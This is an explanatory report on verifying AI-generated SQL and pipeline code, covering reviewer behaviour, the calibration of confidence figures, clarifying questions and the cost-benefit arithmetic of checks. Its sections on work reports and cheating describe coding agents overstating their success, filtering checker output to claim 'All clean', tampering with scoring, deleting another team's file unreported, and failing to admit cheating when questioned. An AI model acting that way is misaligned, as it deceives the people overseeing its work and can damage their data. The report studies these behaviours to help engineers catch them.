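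Reviewers have good reason not to trust an AI's tests without checking them, since the tests can repeat the mistakes in the code. Reviewers can also miss errors themselves. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites a 2026 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labeling the code as written by a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

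The survey and the experiment needn't contradict each other. The survey asked people to compare human-written and AI-written changes directly, always with the human-written case first, which may have encouraged them to describe a contrast. They may also treat real AI-written changes differently for reasons that a label doesn't capture. Among reviewers who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 41% worried that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, about 30% mentioned the lack of someone who could answer for the code, and 29% worried that the code looked right but wasn't.

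*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution about changes that had already passed their automated checks. For all eight types of change in the survey, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. These differences probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and also mentioned *human* explanation.

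Refactoring is an odd place to be strictest in data pipelines, because a row-by-row comparison of the old and new output is much better evidence than an explanation of why the two should match. A reviewer who has seen a clean comparison and still holds up a routine refactoring may be relying too little on the assistant. Asking for an explanation makes more sense for a new definition of revenue, which has no old output to compare.

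Reviewers' strictness also makes no difference to changes they never look at, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites repository studies in which most AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites research in which people judged code by whether it was readable, seemed plausible or passed its tests, rather than whether it was correct.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer despite signs of an error, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For instance, an engineer might notice that March revenue looks high but let it pass because the assistant reported that all the tests passed. Gu and colleagues note that even experts are susceptible.

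An engineer may approve a faulty query because of automation bias. She may also approve it because she misread the request or doesn't know the data, and then she might have made the same mistake on her own. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare people who have the automation with people who don't.

Ipeirotis and Zheng made such a comparison, but its results are only weak evidence of bias, because the gap in plausible wrong answers could be due to chance.

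*Plausible Is Not Enough* describes more direct evidence of misplaced confidence, from a security experiment in which Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people who were more confident in an AI tool scrutinised its output less. Their lower scrutiny may be bias, but it may also be reasonable if they were more confident because the tool was good at their tasks.

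The evidence that people miss errors in data code is stronger than the evidence that automation bias is the main reason. The right remedy depends on the cause. If engineers defer too much to the assistant, it may help to have them write down an expected result before they see its answer. If they miss a faulty join because they don't know that guest orders have no customer ID, being more suspicious won't help. They need a colleague who knows the data, a written definition or a query that counts the orders without a customer ID. Interfaces that explain a query step by step may also help, though the engineer still has to know what the right steps are.

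### What it means not to check everything

Surveys of developers often report low trust in AI code alongside patchy checking, as if the two were contradictory. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people who use AI in their jobs, most of them software engineers. Sonar's press release (2026) summarized the results as "96% Don't Fully Trust Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It". Sonar sells software that verifies code, so it benefits if readers conclude that developers check too little.

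The headline overstates the survey's answers. Only 4% of respondents completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct. The 96% figure covers everyone else, including those who somewhat agreed. The 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it, and another 27% apparently agreed somewhat. In a separate question, 95% said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

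"Before committing" is also a narrow condition. Committing a change saves it in the project's version history, and developers often do this on a private copy, long before the code reaches production. An engineer who commits a draft, runs the data tests and then asks a colleague for a review could truthfully say that she doesn't always check before committing.

The two figures together mean that at least 48% of respondents neither trust AI code completely nor completely agree that they always check it. That can be sensible. For example, an engineer might check her assistant's joins but not its date conversions because she knows how reliable it is at each.

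Whether it is reasonable to skip a check depends on what happens if the code is wrong. If the shop's engineer wants a rough count of customers who have ordered only once, to decide whether the question deserves proper analysis, a 5% error would do no harm, but it would matter a great deal in the monthly revenue report. Sonar found that 88% of respondents' teams or companies used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% used it for business-critical services. But the published results don't show which kind of work people had in mind when they said they didn't always check. If they skipped checks mostly on prototypes, there may be little to worry about.

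Some engineers probably check too little. A rough query can end up in a nightly report months later, when nobody remembers that its author never checked it. And the scientist who read less as the code grew more complicated did not decide how much to read based on the harm an error could do. To show that engineers check too little, a survey would have to measure which changes went unchecked, how many of those were faulty and how much harm the faults did.

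Even a survey in which everyone reported always checking would not show how well people find errors. The participants whose recordings Ipeirotis and Zheng analysed consulted the schema on nearly every task, with or without an assistant, and still submitted many wrong answers.

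## What an assistant's confidence, questions and reports are worth

An assistant usually comments on the SQL it writes. It may give a confidence figure, ask which definition of revenue the user means, or report that all tests pass. If these comments were reliable, an engineer could use them to decide which parts of the work to read closely. Researchers can measure their reliability much as they would a data test's, by comparing them with what turned out to be true.

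### What a confidence figure means

An assistant's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the assistant is right. Of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, describes the engineer's attitude.) Suppose an assistant writes ten transformations, gives a confidence of 90% for five of them and 60% for the other five, and an engineer later establishes which ones were correct:

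| Stated confidence | The five results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | correct, correct, correct, correct, wrong | 80% |
| 60% | correct, correct, wrong, wrong, wrong | 40% |

The assistant was overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each group. Here it is 0.15, where a perfectly calibrated assistant would score 0.

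Well-calibrated figures don't necessarily help an engineer choose what to check. If the assistant had given 60% to all ten transformations, it would have been perfectly calibrated, since six were correct, but she couldn't have used the figures to find the four wrong ones. For that, correct outputs need higher figures than wrong ones. A common way to measure this is to pair each correct output with each wrong one and count how often the correct one has the higher figure, with ties counting half. In the table's 24 pairs, the correct output has the higher figure in 12 and ties in 10, for a score of 71%. Giving 60% to everything scores 50%, the same as chance. An assistant that gave 99% to the six correct outputs and 98% to the four wrong ones would be badly calibrated but would score 100%, and an engineer who had noticed the pattern could find every error.

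The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The assistant's figures for the ten transformations score 0.225. Giving each transformation the overall success rate of 60% would score 0.24, so in this example the assistant's figures are slightly better than the overall rate alone.

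### Measurements on generated code

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, gave three models 100 Python tasks that invite security mistakes and collected 36,000 programs. After each program, one request asked the model how likely it was that the code worked, and another asked how likely it was that the code was secure. Tests then determined the truth. These are the results for whether the code worked:

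| Model | Programs that worked | Expected calibration error | Programs that failed despite a confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 0.55–0.59 | about 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% | 0.42–0.44 | about 44% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14% | 0.77–0.78 | about 83% |

The last column gives a share of all programs, and for each model it includes at least 95% of those that failed. An engineer who checked only the programs with a confidence below 80% would therefore have missed nearly every faulty one. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best of the three, with a Brier score of about 0.43, but giving every program the same 54% chance would have scored better, at 0.25.

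The security results are harder to interpret. The researchers told the model to assume that the code worked, but they counted a program as secure only if it did work. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from this mismatch. About 33% of all GPT-4o-mini's programs were both insecure and rated at 80% confidence or more. Siddiq and colleagues mistakenly describe this figure as the share of high-confidence programs that were insecure. That share must be at least 70%, because only about 14% of the model's programs were secure by the study's definition.

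Two attempts to get better confidence figures show why calibration isn't enough. When GPT-4o-mini had to list possible vulnerabilities before giving a figure, its calibration error fell to about 0.07 at the most random setting, but its average confidence had dropped to about 15%, close to the 12% of programs that were secure. Its Brier score of 0.12 was no better than the 0.11 it would have got by giving 12% to every program. The other method gave all 20 programs for a task the same confidence, equal to the share of them that passed the tests. This has almost no calibration error by construction, but it can't distinguish between the 20 programs, and anyone who has the tests can run them instead.

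The confidence figures were even less useful in real projects. Siddiq and colleagues asked the models to fix known vulnerabilities in existing software with many files. On average, 16.4% of GPT-4o-mini's fixes were secure, and 83.2% were insecure with a stated confidence of at least 80%, so the model was highly confident in nearly all its failures. Many of the fixes failed because the project would no longer build, which an engineer would notice immediately, but calibration was still poor among those that did build.

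None of these tasks involved SQL transformations, and the models are far behind the best current ones, which are right more often and may be better calibrated. But the explanation Siddiq and colleagues suggest would also apply to a data pipeline. Whether code works depends partly on information the model doesn't have when it writes the code, such as configuration. For SQL, that includes the data. For example, the join between `orders` and `shipments` doesn't show that 50 orders went out in two parcels.

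A team that wants to use an agent's confidence figures can test the agent on old tickets, record the figures, and count how often the agent was right at each confidence level.

### Questions and refusals

An assistant can also express doubt by asking a question or declining to answer, but it first has to detect that something is wrong with the request. Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, built a system that attempts this for a cancer research database with 25 tables. The prompt describes the tables, columns and relationships and gives rules for when to reply "unanswerable question". A program adds examples of answerable and unanswerable questions similar to the new one. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, then either writes SQL or declines.

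They tested the system on 80 questions that it should have declined, ten in each of eight categories. With the rules alone, it declined 37% of them. With both kinds of example, it declined close to 80%, but the rate depended heavily on what was wrong with the question:

- It detected nearly all questions that SQL can't answer, that need a column the database doesn't have, or that fall outside the subject of the database.
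- It detected half of the questions about values that don't exist, such as genes active in "Martian cancer tissues".
- It detected only 30% of the questions that several columns could answer, such as one that asked for a gene's "score" without specifying which.

The last category is the most worrying for pipelines because it resembles the choice in Hex's benchmark, where five columns could all pass for revenue. The model often found one suitable column and wrote a query without recognising that there were others. The 30% is imprecise because each category had only ten questions, but it suggests that an engineer shouldn't assume her request was clear just because the model didn't ask a question.

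Missing values should be easier to detect for an agent that can query the data, because the schema alone shows that a `city` column exists but not whether any customer lives in Dresden.

Saxer and colleagues also tried sending database errors back to the model so it could correct its SQL, with up to three retries. This eliminated the errors but increased the number of incorrect results, so some queries that had failed with an error now returned wrong results without one.

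Detection rates could be lower in everyday use, because the unanswerable examples in the prompt came from the same set of questions as the test (excluding the question the model had to judge). Newer models might do better, especially if they can inspect the tables.

A system that declines more often will also decline some requests it should have answered. Saxer and colleagues found that accuracy on 99 answerable questions stayed at about 60% when they added unanswerable examples to the prompt. That is encouraging, but the model may still have declined some of those questions needlessly, because declining a question it would have got wrong anyway doesn't lower its accuracy.

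Research they cite found problems in 20% of the questions users put to a commercial text-to-SQL product. Suppose 20 of an engineer's 100 requests are unclear, and her assistant asks about 16 of these and 8 of the clear ones. She gets 24 questions, a third of them unnecessary. If it asks about 40 of the clear ones instead, she gets 56 questions and will probably start answering without much thought, just as teams mute a data test that raises too many false alarms.

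The number of questions matters less if the assistant asks only what it can't find out itself. It can query the shop's data to see whether any order has two shipments, but it can't tell from the data which day a refund belongs to. It can still calculate March revenue using each date and include the difference in its question, so the engineer can judge whether to ask finance.

### Disclosed assumptions

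An assistant can make an assumption, say so, and continue, rather than stopping to ask about everything. In the dbt Labs case where user IDs repeated across tenants (separate customer environments), a useful disclosure would have been: "I assumed user_id is unique across tenants; this query tests it."

```sql
select user_id
from events
group by user_id
having count(distinct tenant_id) > 1
```

If the query returns any rows, the assumption is false and a join on `user_id` alone may combine different people. The engineer can check this in seconds without trusting the assistant, as long as she reads the query before relying on its result.

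Many tools instead display a general warning that AI output may contain mistakes. The warning is true, but it is the same for every output, so it doesn't help the engineer decide which joins to check first. A confidence of 60% on all ten transformations has the same problem.

An assistant can't disclose an assumption it hasn't noticed, and it could easily have missed the one about user IDs. The engineer could reduce this risk by asking for a list of every join, with the columns that must be unique for the join not to repeat rows and a query to check that they are unique. The user ID would then be on the list even if it didn't seem suspicious. A transformation with thirty joins would produce a long list, so the assistant should run the queries and put the failures first.

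### Reports of completed work

When an agent works unattended for an hour, its final report may be the only account of the work that the engineer reads. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with the agents' own records. They obtained 435 reports, at most one per session, from 500 randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. One researcher checked the statements in each report against the preceding conversation, commands and outputs, and a second verified the judgements. They counted a statement as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported, so some unfaithful statements may have been true.

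Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful statement, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual statements were sound. An automatic detector's published scores imply that about 484 of the 2,356 statements it was tested on, or one in five, were unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 statements that agents acknowledged were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In others, it had misreported what a command had shown (13%), given an unsupported or incorrect technical explanation (12%), or credited work or results to the wrong file, feature or version (8%). Because users had noticed all of these problems, the sample probably underrepresents subtle ones.

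Several cases would be familiar to data engineers:

- An agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create missing database tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The routine discarded every piece of SQL because each one began with a comment.
- In a database migration, all versions of a table were supposed to have the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but the code skipped the indexes for tables whose key already consisted of several columns.
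- An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a line that said it had checked 236 files, and then reported "All clean". The checker can print that line even when it finds problems.

In each case the agent had made real edits or run real checks, but it claimed more than they justified. An engineer who confirms that the two index tests passed still doesn't know whether the migration is complete.

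After a user challenged a statement, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under 6 minutes. These figures don't cover errors that nobody challenged.

A second agent can help screen reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into statements and compares each one with the log. Judging by its scores, it caught about 421 of the 484 unfaithful statements and raised 42 false alarms. When they just asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught about 289. They caution that their own judgements may share some errors with the detector, which would make it look better than it is. The detector also can't find facts that are missing from the log. If an agent never looked for guest orders, its report can describe its work accurately even though the table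 is faulty.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents should report what they checked, under what conditions, and what remains open. For the shop's table of shipped orders, an agent could write, "The table has 1,000 rows and its total matches `orders`. I have not tested orders placed by guests." This is better than "The table is correct," which is too strong, or "I made some changes that may contain errors," which is useless. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

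The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions and worked on public projects, so the rates may differ at companies and for pipeline work. An engineer should still compare a few of her own agent's reports with the logs before assuming they are accurate.

### Passing the tests by cheating

An agent can also pass a check without doing what the user wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team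 was still using, and did not report the deletion.

The rates for some of the 20 models were:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. It keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it hard to judge how closely they resemble pipeline work.

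Instructions can make cheating much more common. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) experimented with six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An engineer who tells an agent only to make the tests pass is giving a similar instruction. If the project already contains tests with hard-coded results, like the one an agent wrote in Noonan's trial, the agent may also have an example to copy.

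Asking an agent afterwards what it did is unreliable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, questioned models about their behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they said the action was permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate as 12.6% of 475 runs. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent changed any tests should check the list of changed files.

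### Which statements need evidence

An engineer can act on an assistant's questions, refusals and admissions of unfinished work without verifying them first. If the assistant wrongly says that a column doesn't exist or that it couldn't run the tests, she loses a few minutes finding out. She can also use the assumptions it discloses to decide what to check.

Statements that would lead her to stop checking need evidence with them:

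| Statement | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|
| "The join doesn't repeat orders." | A query that counts rows per order, and its output |
| "Revenue matches the source." | Both totals and the queries that produced them |
| "All tests pass." | The complete test log, the version of the code it covers, and any changes to the tests |
| "The fix is live." | The version that is now running in production |
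| "Late payments caused the gap." | The size of the gap with and without late payments |
| "Everything is done." | A result for each requirement, and a list of those not yet checked |

The evidence should come from a system the agent can't edit, such as the warehouse's query history or the team's own test server. An agent that pastes output into its report can leave out the lines that matter, as happened with the code checker. For an important figure, the engineer can rerun the query herself.

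The table does not include "I am 90% confident" because nothing attached to a single output could support that claim. The only useful evidence would be a record of how often the assistant had been right when it claimed 90% confidence in the past.

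## How much checking a change deserves

Whether a check is worth the effort depends on how likely the change is to be wrong, how likely the check is to expose the error, and how much harm the error would do. A team that demands evidence for every statement an assistant makes, reruns every query and has a colleague read every line might spend more time on checks than it saves by using the assistant.

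### A rule for a single check

Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the detection rate of the check, *L* the loss that the team avoids by catching the error now, and *c* the cost of the check, including people's time. On average, the check pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 10% of an assistant's changes are wrong, a check exposes half of the wrong ones, and catching an error saves $1,000. Over 100 changes, the check will catch about five errors and save about $5,000, or $50 per change. The check is worth running if it costs $20 per change but not if it costs $80.

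*L* is less than the full cost of an error, because someone has to repair the change either way. If a wrong table would cost the team $1,200 when someone discovers it next month but $200 to repair today, *L* is $1,000.

Factories have long used a version of this rule for incoming parts. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above a tipping point, and none if it is below. Baudin (2017) gives that point as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. This is the same rule with a detection rate of 100%. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, describes cases in which full inspection saved money when Deming's criterion called for it. He also says it is critical to assume that someone monitors the process continuously and keeps out batches made while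 it was out of control. That assumption fails for an AI assistant whose vendor changes the model.

### What a passed check leaves behind

Suppose *p* is 26.2%, the share of attempts that failed in Snowflake's benchmark with the best combination of model and harness. Suppose also that a team's tests catch 60% of faulty changes and never reject sound ones. The test figures and the dollar amounts below are invented, and a team would need to replace all these inputs with its own.

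Out of 1,000 changes, 262 are wrong and 738 are sound. The tests catch 157 of the wrong ones and let 105 through. Of the 843 changes that pass, 105 are therefore wrong, or about 12%. As a formula:

chance of error after a pass = *p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

Now suppose a colleague can review a change in an hour, at a cost of $100, and finds half of the remaining faults. Each review has about a 6.2% chance of catching an error, so it pays if *L* is more than about $1,600. Without the tests, the threshold would be about $760. If an error would cost $1,000, a review is worthwhile for an untested change but not for one that has passed the tests.

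Finding half of the faults that remain after testing is harder than finding half of all faults, because reviewers and tests often catch the same ones. Suppose the reviewer working alone would find 131 of the 262 faults, but the tests also catch 100 of those. She then finds only 31 of the 105 faults the tests miss, and the review is worth its cost only if *L* is more than about $2,700. She can find more of them by concentrating on questions the tests don't cover, such as whether the query includes the right orders.

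### Order, depth and false alarms

Running the cheaper checks first usually makes sense. If tests cost $5 per change and review costs $100, testing all 1,000 changes and reviewing the 843 that pass costs $89,300. Reviewing all 1,000 and then testing the 869 that pass costs about $104,300. If the two checks catch faults independently, the team finds the same 210 faults in either order. When a failed check ends the process, the team should start with the check that has the lowest ratio of cost to detection rate. Here that ratio is $8 for the tests and $200 for the review.

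The rule also helps a reviewer decide when to stop. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes in its mathematical model that more effort finds more errors, but at a diminishing rate. Suppose each hour of review costs $100 and finds half of the remaining faults, and an error would cost $5,000. After the tests, the first hour prevents an average loss of $311. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of error falls to 6.6%, so the second hour is worth $166. If she again finds nothing, a third hour is worth only $86, which is less than it costs, so she should stop after two.

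Extra checking by the agent itself may not catch more errors. In Snowflake's comparison, Claude Code with Opus 5 ran 1.5 times as many queries as CoCo with the same model to verify its tables, but solved slightly fewer tasks. Snowflake sells CoCo, so it has an interest in describing the extra queries as waste. A team can count how many errors such queries find in its own projects.

A check that sometimes rejects sound work has another cost. If it wrongly rejects a share *f* of sound changes, and each false alarm costs *a* to investigate, the rule becomes

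*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a*

Suppose *f* is 5% and *a* is $60. Among the 1,000 changes, the tests would raise about 37 false alarms. These would cost about $2,200, or $14 for each fault the tests caught. Only 5 in 1,000 of the nightly loads were faulty, so the same false alarm rate would cost about $600 per fault there. As assistants make fewer errors, false alarms will likewise make up a larger share of the cost of checking their work.

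### When checking costs as much as writing

If a thorough check takes as long as writing the code, the engineer also has to consider writing it herself. Developers already seem to make this comparison. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). In the survey, 59% said they worked without an agent when that would be faster or easier, and 38% said they did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

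Suppose a transformation takes two hours to write and two hours to check thoroughly, so either costs $200. The engineer makes a mistake in 15% of the transformations she writes herself, and the assistant in 26.2%. Leaving repairs aside, the average cost of each option, including errors that get through, is:

| Option | If an error costs $500 | If an error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the assistant's code unchecked | $131 | $1,310 |
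| Check it, catching 90% of errors | $213 | $331 |
| Check it, catching 30% of errors | $292 | $1,117 |
| Write it by hand, unchecked | $275 | $950 |

When an error would do little harm, the engineer should accept the code. When it would do a lot of harm, checking the code is much better than writing her own if she can find most of the faults, but worse if she finds only 30%. If she writes her own version, she can compare its output with the assistant's for little extra work.

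In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker's expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated to AI, so the best share is usually all or none. A slight difference in skill at finding errors can therefore change the best option from manual work to delegation with checks, or from checking to accepting everything. The model assumes that workers know their own skill and the AI's reliability, but people in the studies of error detection often seemed not to know how well they had checked, so real choices will probably be less clear-cut.

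### What makes an error expensive

*L* is roughly the harm per day times the number of days until someone notices, plus the extra cost of cleaning up. Suppose a faulty stock report costs the online shop $50 a day in bad orders, nobody notices for 40 days, and the cleanup costs $1,000. The loss is $3,000, so a $100 review of the tested change is worthwhile. If an alert would expose the fault after two days, when the cleanup costs only $200, the loss is $300 and the review isn't worthwhile. Faster discovery can replace some checking in advance, provided the alert detects this kind of fault.

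The daily harm depends partly on how many people and programs use the table. An engineer can use the project's recorded dependencies to count the downstream tables and reports, but she may also have to ask who has copied the data into a spreadsheet. A table with a single reader can still have a large *L* if that person uses it to set prices.

Financial and legal uses often have a date after which an error becomes much more expensive. If finance finds the double counting in the $105,000 table the day before it files the accounts, somebody has to rerun a query, but after filing, the company may have to correct a public document. The check is therefore most valuable just before the filing, and an alert that takes a week can't replace it.

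Being able to reverse a change lowers the loss from an error, though it doesn't make the error less likely. The team can usually rebuild a transformation from its source tables, but it can't recall an email sent to the wrong customers or recover a deleted column without a backup. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or reverse.

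*L* also depends on who bears the loss. If a wrong revenue figure costs the company $20,000 but costs the engineer only an awkward afternoon, worth $500 to her, the $100 review prevents an average loss of $1,240 for the company and $31 for her. She may skip it even if she is unbiased and doesn't trust the AI too much. Huang and colleagues show that in such cases AI can make a worker's results worse for the employer, even when the worker chooses rationally. Better AI can even reduce quality for some workers by encouraging them to delegate too much. If a company wants its own losses to determine how much people check, it has to give them time to check and count that time as part of the job.

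### Four changes

In the table below, the chance of error is the chance that a fault remains after any automated tests. The review costs $100 and finds half of the remaining faults. These inputs are again illustrative.

| Change | Chance of error | *L* | Average loss prevented by review | Review worth $100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory query | 25% | $200 | $25 | No |
| Staging table | 2% | $3,000 | $30 | No |
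| Revenue metric | 12.4% | $20,000 | $1,240 | Yes |
| Destructive migration without a backup | 5% | $100,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| The same migration with a tested backup | 5% | $2,000 | $50 | No |

An exploratory query, such as the rough count of one-time customers, is quite likely to be wrong, but the worst probable outcome is a few hours of wasted analysis. A two-minute look at the result costs about $3, and even if it catches only one error in five, it prevents an average loss of $10. If someone later schedules the query as a nightly report, *L* needs a new estimate.

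A staging table is a lightly cleaned copy of a source table, with clearer column names and corrected types. Many other tables may depend on it, but an assistant rarely gets such simple work wrong. Cheap tests can also compare the staging table's rows and values with the source. A review would be worth its cost only if *L* exceeded $10,000 or the remaining chance of error exceeded about 7%.

The revenue metric deserves several checks, but more hours from the same reviewer may not be the best choice. If finance wants refunds deducted and the request didn't mention them, another engineer could read the SQL for a whole day and would almost certainly miss the error. A ten-minute question to finance would probably expose it.

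For the migration, suppose the shop moves customers' cities into a table of dated addresses and then deletes the old `city` column. A tested backup reduces *L* from $100,000 to $2,000. With a 5% chance of error, the backup prevents an average loss of $4,900, while the review prevents $2,500. The team should make the backup first, after which the review would cost more than it saves. The backup only helps if someone notices the error before the backup expires, so the team may prefer to rename the column and delete it some months later, once it is clear that nothing depends on it.

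### Estimating the chance of error from samples

The chance of error is the easiest of these inputs to measure. A team can group the assistant's changes by kind, such as type conversions, joins and new metrics, pick some of each at random, and have an engineer check them much more thoroughly than usual. If the sample comes from the assistant's first versions, the share of wrong ones estimates *p*, but if it comes from changes that have already passed the usual tests, the share estimates the error rate that remains after testing. Picking changes because they look suspicious would exaggerate the error rate.

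Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence than it seems. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a formula for surgeons who have seen no complications in *n* patients. When *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/*n*. If an engineer audits 60 joins and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate 60 joins in a row would be free of errors about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 joins with no errors. If the audit catches only 80% of errors, finding none in 60 joins allows a rate of about 6%.

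It may seem prudent to use the upper limit as *p*, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that this can backfire when people use the figure in further decisions. The paper recommends combining the sample with what people already know, and using the full range of plausible rates. Suppose the 60 clean joins had already passed the tests, an error would cost $10,000, and a $100 review would find half of the errors:

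| How the team estimates the chance of error | Estimate | Average loss prevented by review |
|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% limit | 5% | $250 |
| Average, if all rates were equally plausible beforehand | 1.6% | $81 |
| Average, if the team also counts 5 errors in 100 similar changes | 3.1% | $156 |

The review is worth doing in the first and last rows but not in the middle one. The last estimate uses the most information, provided the 100 earlier changes are similar. If the engineer relied on the upper limit, she might also write the joins by hand because the assistant could be wrong 5% of the time, even though she is wrong more often than that herself.

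Past results are less reliable evidence when the model or data source changes. The team could give them less weight, for example by counting 60 clean joins as 20, which raises the upper limit to about 14%. It should also keep auditing a small random share of the changes it would otherwise accept unchecked. Auditing one join provides information about the others, whereas Deming's rule against partial inspection assumes that inspecting a part is useful only for that part. Without audits, the team might not notice that the assistant had got worse until somebody found a wrong report.

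Sixty audits at two hours each cost $12,000, which is reasonable for a team that makes a thousand such changes a year and might save a $100 review on each. A team that makes forty would do better to start with solved tickets and published results, and accept a rough estimate.

### Where the calculation can mislead

Few teams can say what a wrong revenue figure would cost, but they often need only judge whether the cost is above or below a threshold, such as $1,600. Reviewing the revenue metric would still pay even if the loss were a tenth of the estimate. Near the threshold, the estimate matters more, but a mistaken decision also costs less. If the true loss is $2,000, skipping the review costs the team an average of $24.

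Rare, very large losses are a more serious problem. Suppose 99 out of 100 errors cost $500 and one costs $500,000. The average is about $5,500, so a $100 review is well worth its cost. But a team that has seen twenty errors has probably never seen the expensive one and will estimate *L* at $500, which makes the review look wasteful. Past incidents are therefore a poor guide for changes that could destroy data or move money. An average can also be the wrong measure for a small company that could not survive the loss. When a change could cause a very large loss, it is safer to limit the possible damage and require certain checks every time, regardless of the calculated result.

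Errors are also correlated, which affects the rule. One misunderstanding of revenue can spread to twenty transformations, so *L* should include the harm from all twenty. Sixty clean audits of joins to the same table are weak evidence about joins to other tables. Snowflake's repeated attempts suggest that an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again.

This last point affects how much a passed test should reassure an engineer. Suppose the assistant's first version fails the tests and its second has a 70% chance of being wrong, which is within the range implied by Snowflake's results. If the second version passes tests that catch 60% of faults, the chance of error is still about 48%, and the $100 review is worth its cost if *L* is more than about $410, rather than $1,600. The 70% may be too high, because Snowflake's repeated attempts were fresh starts without feedback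 from a failed test. But an agent that has seen the failure may write code that satisfies the test without fixing the cause. An engineer should therefore know how many attempts a change needed, because one that passed on the third try usually deserves a closer look than one that passed on the first.

### Whether people's checking follows costs and stakes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that people's behaviour broadly followed this logic. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Drawing the AI's proposed path on the maze made its answer easier to check. On easy mazes, the path didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers, but they accepted fewer on hard mazes, where solving the maze took much more effort than following the path. The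 15 people whose display also changed the path's colour where it crossed a wall accepted no wrong answers. In another experiment, with 114 participants, raising the bonus for each correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 also made people accept wrong answers less often.

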